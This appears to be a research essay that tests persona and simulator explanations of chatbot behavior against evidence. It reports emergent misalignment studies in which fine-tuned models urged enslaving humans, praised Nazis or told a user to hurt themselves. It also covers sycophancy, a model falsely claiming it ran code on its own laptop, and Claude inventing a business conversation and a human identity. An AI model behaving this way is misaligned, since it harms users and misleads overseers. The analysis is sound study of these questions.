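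As it stands, this explanation is close to ad hoc. It adds a second belief to the theory to explain one odd transcript, and a theory that allows contradictory personas can accommodate any contradictory behavior. A simpler explanation is that post-training rewarded "No" too often on questions of this form, which doesn't require the model to believe they are trick questions.

A test that anyone with access to the model can run could still support the explanation. If the network treats the sum as a trick question, a note that the question comes from a worksheet for six-year-olds should reduce the false "No" answers, and a hint that many people get it wrong should increase them. If the network just has a crude habit of saying "No", both effects would be much smaller.

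Assumptions about the persona are easier to test when researchers fix them beforehand. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories whose characters react in distinctive ways to a trigger, such as a sentence forbidding someone to recommend something. When the trigger later appeared in a chat, the model behaved like whichever character was more like an assistant. It did so even when the trigger came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations. Base models prompted with a few sample exchanges to play a persona showed the same pattern. Researchers can judge which character is more like an assistant before seeing the result, so their prediction of which persona the model will select could be wrong.

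### Code, cats and coins

The assumption about context also works well in at least one case. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly braces, it replied with many lines of Python. Marks and colleagues explain that programmers use this expression as a placeholder in scripts that send a user's text to a chatbot. The network apparently continued the conversation as if it were part of such a script.

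This explanation was first offered after the fact, but it passes most of the tests for a refinement. It needs no new mechanism, since the network is still continuing a document, though a different one. It also predicts that other common placeholders should produce code, and that the same word inside an ordinary sentence should not. A rival explanation based on rewards does not obviously predict either result, since developers are unlikely to reward a chatbot for answering users with stray Python.

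A related example supports the claim. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. Instead of a poem, the model produced the closing lines of a file for Jupyter, a program for writing and running code. A base model might well do the same.

The evidence counts more heavily against the assumption about how far post-training reaches. Marks and colleagues also wrote a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem of a kind Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant a harmful task it strongly prefers to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favored whichever side led to the preferred task, while its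 base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

A pure predictor of human text should not do this, and Marks and colleagues accept the result as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained network is still only a predictor. But they list three ways to accommodate it. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Or there may be "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes, including other characters' lines.

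Persona leakage keeps the idea that all the preferences belong to a character. It doesn't fit the coin toss well, though, because a person's preferences don't normally decide how a coin lands. It also makes the theory less precise, since any trace of the Assistant outside its own lines can now count as leakage. To refine the theory, it would have to predict how much leakage will occur and where. For instance, it might predict that a villain in a story will share the Assistant's taste for dice problems, and that the effect will be weaker the less the villain resembles an assistant.

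### Looking where the light is

Marks and colleagues admit that behavior is often hard to judge, but they also cite evidence from inside the network. If the Assistant is a persona from pretraining, the network should represent it with features (patterns of internal activity) that it already used for other characters. Researchers have found many features that represent traits of both the Assistant and people in the training text, and few features seem to be new. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

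They also caution that features a network has reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it learned from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find reused features, whatever the true proportion. This is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. The low count of new features would then partly reflect the limits of the tools.

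Tools for finding features may miss new ones learned in post-training. This caveat makes the persona selection model harder to confirm, so it can hardly be an ad hoc addition to protect the model from contrary results. Researchers could test the tools by training a small network to acquire a known number of new features in post-training and measuring what fraction the tools recover. If the tools miss most of them, the apparent reuse of features in commercial models is weak evidence for the persona selection model.

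### The missing typos

Typos are common online but very rare in chatbot output. Taken literally, the claim that a model continues its training text implies that the model should misspell words about as often as the writers of that text did.

Some proponents of simulator theory deal with this by adding a "peaked" version of the chatbot's probability, P(B | C, T, x), for what users actually see:

P_peaked(B | C, T, x).

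When P is small, P_peaked is usually far smaller, for two reasons. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on the most typical replies, an effect known as mode collapse. The program that samples the tokens then usually makes probable tokens even more likely, or discards improbable ones.

One common sampling setting is the temperature, τ. The program replaces each token's probability pᵢ with

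pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ),

so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the correct spelling has a probability of 99% and ten different typos have 0.1% each. The chance of a typo is 1%. At a temperature of 0.5 the program squares every probability before rescaling, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. If every word in a 500-word page were like this, the expected number of typos would drop from five to 0.005.

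Another setting keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%. Here it would keep only the correct spelling, so the typos would disappear.

The sampling part of the extra term does predict something new. If a base model is sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoffs, typos should return at roughly the rate found in similar text, and they should be more frequent after a sloppy forum post than after an encyclopedia article. If the model still spelled almost perfectly, the sampling explanation would be wrong.

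The explanation also implies that restoring the full distribution should increase typos much more than factual errors. A typo usually depends on one improbable token, which the program can easily remove, while a false statement can consist entirely of probable tokens. The explanation connects the missing typos to a known mechanism and applies to many behaviors besides spelling, so it is a good refinement by the criteria of WillPetillo and colleagues.

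The mode-collapse part deserves less credit, at least when it shares a symbol with the sampling part. Users can often change the temperature, but they can't undo post-training. If a chatbot still made no typos at a temperature of 1, a defender could say that mode collapse had removed them, and the shared symbol P_peaked would hide the change of explanation. It would be better to use separate terms, and to measure the effect of post-training by comparing the chatbot with its base model at the same settings.

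WillPetillo and colleagues distinguish a theory's "big" predictions, which matter but are hard to check, from its "small" ones, which are unimportant in themselves but easy to test. They give three big predictions for simulator theory, including that AI built on language models is less likely than many feared to pursue alien goals single-mindedly. They wrote in July 2025 only that "further research is needed" on the small ones. Counting typos at two sampling temperatures would be an easy first test.

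## Emergent misalignment, a surprise explained afterwards

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behavior that can appear after researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow flawed task. Supporters of simulator theory and of the persona selection model both count it as a success, although they published their explanations after the result. It is still a better test of those explanations than most strange chatbot behavior, because the discoverers asked other researchers what they expected before announcing the result. One supporter of simulator theory can also point to an essay from more than a year earlier.

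### The experiment and its controls

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 short exchanges in which a user, apparently a novice, asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Many of its answers were normal, but in others it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for leading Nazis. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

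Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team had selected, but only 6% on 48 that it had preregistered. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) lists the topics of those 48 as creative writing, medical advice, vulnerable users and problems with humans. Any claim to have foreseen the effect should be tested against the 6% figure, since nobody chose those questions for their striking answers.

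In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described three comparison models. One, trained on secure code, showed no misalignment. Another, trained on insecure code that users had requested for a stated reason, showed almost none. The third was trained to comply with harmful requests, as a "jailbroken" chatbot does. It behaved quite differently from the original insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests.

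The control in which users requested the flaws matters most for a corpus explanation. The assistant's code was the same as in the main experiment and only the users' messages differed, so the flaws alone can't explain the broad change. Code with a hidden flaw suggests a malicious or careless author, but the same code suggests a helpful teacher when the user has asked for the flaw for a security class.

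The team also found the effect after training on number sequences that a model had generated under instructions to be evil. These sequences were full of numbers such as 666 and 911. Sequences generated without those instructions did not produce the effect.

### Who expected it

The team discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, it gave researchers who did not know the results a list of real findings mixed with decoys and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising. Because they could not tell which findings were real, the survey guarded well against hindsight bias.

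In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the survey "a little survey". He didn't say how many people responded or what ratings they gave, so his account gives no probability to compare with anyone's forecast. He also said he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, mention a "pre-registered survey of experts" that failed to predict the result. This is probably the original team's survey rather than independent confirmation, because *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier post by largely the same group as the 2026 paper, credited a survey of experts to the original team.

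*On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the announcement, describes Twitter users who said they had expected the result, and argues that most of them were misreporting what they had thought before. The survey can't show what any of these users believed, but it makes it unlikely that the result was obvious to most researchers.

*Nature*'s referees disagreed as well. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the spread from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". A second referee at first described an "unexpected generalisation effect", but wrote in the next round that the result wasn't surprising. This referee reasoned that narrow training could switch refusal off everywhere, because earlier work had found a single direction in networks' internal activity that controls whether they refuse requests.

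That explanation doesn't fit the result, although it sounds convincing. A model that had unlearned refusal would comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused them, and it gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

### An essay from more than a year before

One supporter of simulator theory has argued that emergent misalignment was obvious over a year in advance, and quotes a passage from their own earlier essay as proof. The passage is about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward replies that get high scores from human raters or from a model trained to imitate them. It warns that the network has already learned every human trick for winning people over, and that training will strengthen any that fool the raters.

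| What the experiment found | What the earlier passage covered |
|---|---|
| The network can produce harmful characters | Stated clearly: it has learned from manipulators, psychopaths and fictional villains |
| Fine-tuning on examples is enough, without rewards | Not covered: the mechanism is a reward given by mistake |
| One bad habit spreads to unrelated topics | Not stated: the rewarded trick itself becomes more common |
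| The effect largely disappears if users ask for the flaw | Not mentioned |
| GPT-4o misbehaves on 6% of the preregistered questions | No rate given |

The third row is the surprising part of the result. The author explains it only in later commentary on the passage, arguing that nobody is a psychopath in only one area of life, so training that brings out a psychopath will cause harm everywhere. The argument is good, but the author wrote it after the result. The examples in the original passage, such as flattery and false confidence, are habits that grow because they earn rewards, and a chatbot could learn to flatter users constantly without ever praising a dictator.

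A reader of the passage in early 2024 could have been nearly certain that rewarding deceit would produce more deceit. But that reader could have given either a 10% or a 60% chance that training on insecure code would make GPT-4o misaligned on at least 5% of unrelated questions, and both answers would have been consistent with the passage. Their log scores would have been −2.30 and −0.51, and their likelihood ratios against a skeptic who gave the result a 5% chance would have been 2 to 1 and 12 to 1. The passage deserves some credit for naming an important ingredient in advance, but it contains no forecast that anyone could score.

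Its author also concedes that nobody guided by simulator theory ran the experiment, though they could have at least a year earlier. At least two members of Betley's team had read janus's essay, and the result still surprised them. Simulator theory may imply the effect when someone works through the argument, but knowing the theory did not lead them to expect it.

### The evil twin

Some readers suspected a related mechanism, the Waluigi hypothesis, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. It holds that training a chatbot to be good also makes an evil version of it easier to bring out. A network that represents an honest, helpful character must also represent what violating those traits would mean, and many stories have villains who seem good until the plot exposes them. Good behavior can't rule out such a villain, because a villain in disguise would behave the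 same way, but a single act of sabotage would be strong evidence of one.

If post-training creates the evil twin along with the good assistant, a base model should show much less emergent misalignment. To test this, the team fine-tuned a base model on the insecure code. The model answered everything in code, so they put their questions inside code templates, for example asking for the text a small web program would show to a bored user. Evans reported that the base model gave misaligned answers more often than post-trained models did in the same format.

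The second referee objected, fairly, that the templates looked too much like the training data, since every model was more misaligned in this format. The team replied that many of the harmful answers, such as one that told the bored user to hurt themselves, had nothing to do with security flaws. It also pointed to a 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who did not need code templates to find a similar degree of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o trained to follow instructions but given no safety training.

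These results count heavily against the version of the hypothesis that depends on post-training. A defender could still say that the pretraining corpus has enough polite characters with evil twins to produce the effect by itself, but that gives no reason to expect base models and chatbots to differ. The original corpus explanation predicted that they would differ, and that prediction failed.

Text about evil AI does not seem to be the main source either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pretraining text differed in how much of it was about AI and in how it portrayed AI behavior. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

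### Looking for the bad character inside the network

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct features, and found features that could increase or reduce the misalignment. The *Peer Review File* lists the five strongest. One is a "toxic persona" feature, connected with toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. Three involve sarcasm or satire, and the last involves sarcastic descriptions of what not to do. Some models that reason in writing before they answer wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona", as Evans mentioned in the 80,000 Hours interview.

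These features support the persona claim better than the harmful answers alone do, because they could have turned out to represent something unrelated to character, such as faulty code. But the researchers found and labeled them after the effect was known, and most people would not have predicted sarcasm from a story about a malicious programmer.

Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran identical responses through the chatbot Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Since the responses were the same, any difference in the network's activity had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, lay largely in the same small set of directions.

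He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing those directions from its activity. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

The experiment is strong evidence that a representation of the speaker plays a causal role, at least in this one model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so they affect more than its spread. Nadaf also started from a finished chatbot, so the representation could have come from post-training as well as from the pretraining corpus. The result therefore supports the persona claim more than the continuation claim.

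### Distance instead of character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve a character. They argue that fine-tuning most affects a model's responses to prompts that the network already represents much like the training prompts. On this view, a model generalizes from bad advice as it would from any other training data, and the harm weakens as the network's representations of prompts get further from those of the training prompts.

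To test this, they took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the network's activity at the last token of each prompt before fine-tuning, as a list of numbers *a*. They averaged the same measurement over the training prompts to get a center, *c*, and defined the distance between prompt and training data as

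d = 1 − (a · c) / (|a| |c|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between *a* and *c*, so the distance is zero when they point the same way. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and had another model grade how harmful their answers were. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, and the negative value here means that prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

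The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to twenty, and reported the layer with the best correlation. Many other layers showed the same trend. Nearly all the starting networks, which they call base models, were chatbots that had already been through post-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found similar predictability using activity from pretrained models as well as from chatbots.

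A result about format is harder for the persona account to explain. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Training data in code format produced about half as much misalignment as the same content in advice format. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is just as dangerous when the advice is inside a function, so it isn't clear why a persona account would have predicted this. The distance account did predict it, because most of the test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code.

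Li and colleagues go further and claim that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
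| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

Each figure is the correlation between distance and harmfulness. The averages support the conclusion, but the average of −0.08 comes from four very different models. In Olmo, instructing the model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning.

The persona selection model also allows the context to change how likely a language model is to play each character, so one bad character need not take over every conversation. A prompt that resembles the training data could therefore bring out the bad character more often, which would produce a correlation much like the one Li and colleagues found. Their result refutes the idea of a complete switch to an evil persona, but Evans had already described a mixture of the old helpful persona and several bad ones.

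Distance ranks prompts, but it doesn't predict whether the misalignment will be common or rare, or explain why a model trained on insecure code should praise Nazis rather than just write worse code. It also largely failed to predict harmfulness when Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight original questions or added random tokens to them. These small changes greatly affected how harmful the answers were, yet the correlations with distance were between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores on other prompts did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. But that direction can't be computed before fine-tuning, so it can't show that the effect was predictable in advance. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) takes up the harder task of predicting misalignment from the training data.

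### How solid is the effect?

Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but the share of misaligned answers varies widely. Turner and colleagues report that after training on insecure code, only 6% of answers from Qwen-Coder-32B, an open coding model, were misaligned and a third were incoherent. The standard chat version of the model did not become misaligned. When they instead used new training data containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and about 99% were coherent.

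A commenter on their post pointed out that the new data look much more like the test questions, many of which ask for open-ended advice, and that GPT-4o's rate on the preregistered questions, 5.7%, was hardly higher than the jailbroken model's 5.2%. The authors replied that telling someone to murder their husband is still far removed from recommending the wrong vitamin. That seems right, but the objection does weaken the most striking part of the original claim, that the effect spreads from code to unrelated subjects.

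The rate of misaligned answers also depends on how it is measured. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humor.

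Neither dataset suggests a malicious author, so a misalignment rate of about 5% might come from any unusual training that weakens a chatbot's earlier safety training. The small Llama model may be more fragile than GPT-4o, which showed no misalignment after training on secure code. But secure code is ordinary material, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility that unusual training data causes misalignment.

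*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports a similar problem. Another small model appeared misaligned after training on several harmless real-world datasets, but researchers who read its answers found that the usual method had counted several types of reply it should have excluded. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways.

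Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), although the title suggests that the effect vanished. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths matched, most of the apparent quick repair disappeared. This is mainly evidence about how easily a misaligned model can be repaired, and it does not refute the original effect.

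The misalignment rates from training on bad advice are too high to be explained by the judge or by odd data. The rate from insecure code, the experiment that surprised people, is much less certain. A forecast of "about 10%" could have been right or wrong depending on the judge, so a fair forecast has to specify the model, the questions and the grading rule.

### Would no effect have fitted just as well?

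Marks and colleagues write that the persona selection model "predicts" emergent misalignment. The formula they use for updating on training examples shows how much of that prediction depends on something they did not measure. Suppose that two characters could explain the insecure code. V is a villain who harms people whenever possible, and S is a saboteur who hides flaws in code but otherwise behaves well. After a set of training examples D,

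P(V | D) / P(S | D) = [P(V) / P(S)] × [P(D | V) / P(D | S)].

The villain and the saboteur both write insecure code, so the last ratio is close to 1 no matter how many examples there are. The training data rule out the honest programmer but don't distinguish between the other two, so how far the harm spreads depends on how common each character was before fine-tuning.

If the saboteur was nine times as common as the villain, the villain has a probability of 10%. If villains give misaligned answers to 60% of questions, the model will give them to 6%, as GPT-4o did. If the saboteur was 99 times as common, the rate would be 0.6%, and the team might never have noticed the misalignment.

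Evans argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that the general villain is more probable because someone wicked only about Python would be very strange. But many spies and embezzlers are pleasant to everyone they aren't cheating. The supporter of simulator theory who called the result obvious also listed possible characters behind the insecure code, including an internet troll, a spy and a security professor's assistant. The troll would misbehave everywhere, but its probability was no more than about 20%. The spy would pretend to be harmless, and the assistant would have nothing to hide. If GPT-4o had stayed harmless outside of code, either the spy or the assistant would have explained that well.

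In some real cases, the effect also did not appear. According to one referee's summary of the original study, insecure code had no broad effect when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. If examples are evidence about the speaker, they should have some effect in a prompt too. Li and colleagues cite later work that did find an effect from prompting, so the first result may have come from a weak test.

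The effect was also weaker or absent in smaller models, and Evans suggests that they may not understand why a hidden flaw is deceptive. This again uses limited capability as an excuse, but researchers could check it by asking the smaller models whether the code is flawed and whether the user knows about the flaw.

Results about the severity of the training data are just as easy to explain afterwards. Turner and colleagues found more misalignment when the medical advice was more outrageous, such as telling someone to eat a rusty nail, while Wang and colleagues found slightly more when the errors were subtle. A supporter of the persona account can explain the first result by saying that outrageous advice reveals a crueler character, and the second by saying that subtle errors reveal a more deceitful one.

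The account makes a firmer prediction about the control with requested flaws. If the network draws conclusions about the speaker, training on hidden flaws should cause more broad harm than training on the same flaws when users ask for them. This held for GPT-4o but not for Nadaf's smaller Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on hidden flaws and 4.5–8.0% after training on requested ones.

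Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, which pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly when the flaws were hidden. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. What the user had asked for apparently affected the network, but too little to show in its behavior.

Researchers could have estimated the missing ratio of villains to saboteurs before anyone fine-tuned GPT-4o. They could have given a base model the openings of many stories about a programmer who secretly plants flaws in a client's code, moved the scene to a dinner party, and counted how often the model wrote the programmer as cruel there too.

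## Odd habits of deployed chatbots and the stories told about them

Most corpus explanations begin when users notice a chatbot doing something strange, rather than with a controlled experiment like the one on insecure code. Within days someone suggests a cause in the training text, and usually nobody tests it.

In the spring of 2026, Claude kept telling people to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of Reddit users had noticed the habit, and one said it often happened at 8:30 in the morning. Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineer, thought Claude was "reflecting that it's read 25,000 books" on the human need for sleep. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded an AI lab, suggested that the cause might be Claude's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation. He also suggested that Claude might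 be wrapping up because the conversation was near the maximum length it can handle. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix.

These explanations are easy to tell apart. If Claude is continuing human text, it should tell people to go to bed far more often when the conversation mentions a late hour than when it mentions breakfast. If long conversations cause the habit, it should depend on the conversation's length rather than the hour mentioned. If the system prompt is responsible, the habit should disappear when the prompt is removed. Nobody quoted in the article had tried any of these tests.

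### The winter break

In November 2023, users began complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave simplified answers and told people to do parts of the work themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change was not intentional. Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

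Rob Lynch tested this "winter break hypothesis" by repeatedly asking GPT-4 Turbo to write a machine-learning program without using existing libraries. One system prompt gave the month as May and another gave it as December. The 477 answers for each month averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. A t-test put the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large (the p-value) at less than one in four million. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the results on his blog.

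This was a good use of a corpus explanation. The hypothesis predicted that a December date would make answers shorter, and they could easily have been equally long or longer. Developers also have no obvious reason to reward short answers in December, so a real seasonal effect would have been hard to explain by post-training.

Another user then failed to reproduce the result. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* reports that this user collected 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* describes what may be the same attempt, by Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Arawjo objected that answer lengths don't follow the bell curve that Lynch's test assumes, and he found no significant difference with a test suited to such data.

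Neither point weakens Lynch's result much. Averages of 477 answers follow a bell curve closely even when single answers don't, unless a few are enormously long. And 80 answers per month are too few to reliably detect a difference of 212 characters, the size Lynch found. Lynch's figures imply that the length of single answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 answers per month, the gap between the averages would have a standard error (a typical error due to chance) of about 100 characters, and a real difference of 212 characters would miss the 0.05 threshold about 44% of the time.

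If the second user's answers varied as much as Lynch's, a p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a gap of about 170 characters, but it doesn't show whether the December answers were shorter or longer. If they were again shorter, the "failed" replication favors an effect of Lynch's size over no effect by about 4 to 1. If they were longer, it favors no effect by more than 300 to 1.

### Any two dates may differ

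A more serious problem is that Lynch compared only two months. Language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, including changes to a date that is irrelevant to the task. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models. Switching from one ordinary date to another changed the length of an answer by 5–27% on average, depending on the model. However, the increases and decreases may largely cancel out, so this doesn't prove that a date can shift the average length by 5%.

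In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models every date of 2024 and measured accuracy instead of length. The best and worst dates differed by up to 14 percentage points on math problems. But on multiple-choice tests, accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year (the median correlation with the date was 0.02). A correlation over the whole year could miss a dip confined to December. However, developers train on much of the same web text, so a habit learned from it should appear in several models, and a date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. GPT-5.1's accuracy also varied by up to 4% within a single week of December 2025, which a seasonal habit can't explain.

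December had an even chance of producing the shorter answers if dates only add noise of this kind, and was almost certain to produce them if the winter-break effect is real. Lynch's result therefore favors a seasonal effect over noise by only about 2 to 1, no matter how many answers he collected for each month. The ratio would be higher if dates rarely shift the average length by as much as 5%. A better test would use many dates from every month, so that December would have only a one-in-twelve chance of producing the shortest answers by luck.

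Even a confirmed effect would not have explained the original complaints, because they began in November and were about unfinished work, a much bigger problem than answers that are 5% shorter. If the cause was a winter break, the problem should also have ended in January and returned the following December. But that January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness". It gave no cause for the problem, and an improvement after the change could no longer count as evidence for the seasonal explanation.

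Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Databricks, told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May. He added that the difference he was explaining was small and "could well just be due to chance". If so, his explanation was plausible even though there was no real effect to explain.

The positive result spread more widely than the doubts about it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven", but Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* treated it as settled. In May 2026, *Laze against the machines*, in the newsletter Blockworks, retold the story as fact. It said ChatGPT "can only have learned that behavior from its training data" and left out the failed replication. It also joked that Claude works less in summer because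 people named Claude spend August in the south of France. Users had complained about Claude in August 2024, but Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, that it had not changed the model and had found no widespread problems. There may therefore have been no summer habit to explain.

### Flattery and goblins

In April 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage their anger. The behavior became much worse with an update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25 and began to withdraw three days later. The abundance of flattery in human text could explain why a model flatters its users, but it doesn't explain the sudden change, because the internet had not become more flattering that week.

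In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own training, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

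This account is also an explanation after the fact. The update included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory, and OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI withdrew all of the changes at once, so we can't tell from the withdrawal which one mattered. Still, its explanation is based on something that changed in April, so it could account for the sudden increase in flattery. A corpus explanation accounts only for a model's ability to flatter people.

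OpenAI had better evidence a year later, when it investigated ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 66.7% of the mentions came from replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all replies. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per reply in that personality as elsewhere. Fantasy novels and gaming forums in the training text would be an obvious explanation for the habit. OpenAI reasoned that a "broad internet trend" would have spread the word fairly evenly across ChatGPT's replies.

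That imbalance doesn't strictly refute a corpus explanation. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor, and people who write in that style may well mention goblins more often.

The evidence from training is harder to dismiss. OpenAI compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies containing those words. Mentions of the creatures also rose during training, as one would expect if a reward had caused them. They rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present.

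OpenAI thinks the habit spread further because developers reused the model's own replies as training examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Mentions fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, then rose again with GPT-5.5. That personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

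The pretraining corpus must have contributed something, since a reward can only reinforce words that a model already produces. But the corpus contributed just as much to thousands of other words that ChatGPT did not start to overuse.

### Chatbots with ancestors

Some odd habits fit the corpus explanation much better. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer used the phrases "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also cite a 2025 study by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake copying a number by hand.

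No obvious reward would encourage a chatbot to describe itself as human, and post-training teaches it early on that it is an AI, which should discourage such language. The match to human text is also specific. People who write about evolution often say "our ancestors" because they are human, so the phrase is a likely continuation in that context, not just one that appears somewhere in the training text. If the habit comes from this text, Claude should say "our" often in answers about diet or prehistory and rarely in answers about bridges or octopuses. Researchers could use a base model to estimate the expected rates.

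In 2025, Anthropic set up a shop in its office with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the manager. After an employee questioned a business conversation that Claude had made up, Claude claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace. The Decoder pointed out that this is the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day, Claude told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic later called the episode a "strange identity crisis" in *Project Vend* (2025).

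The system prompt that Willison quoted in *Project Vend* began by describing Claude as "the owner of a vending machine". Owners are normally people, so the prompt may have suggested a human character. That is compatible with a corpus explanation, but it means that Claude might not have made the claim if the prompt had described an AI manager.

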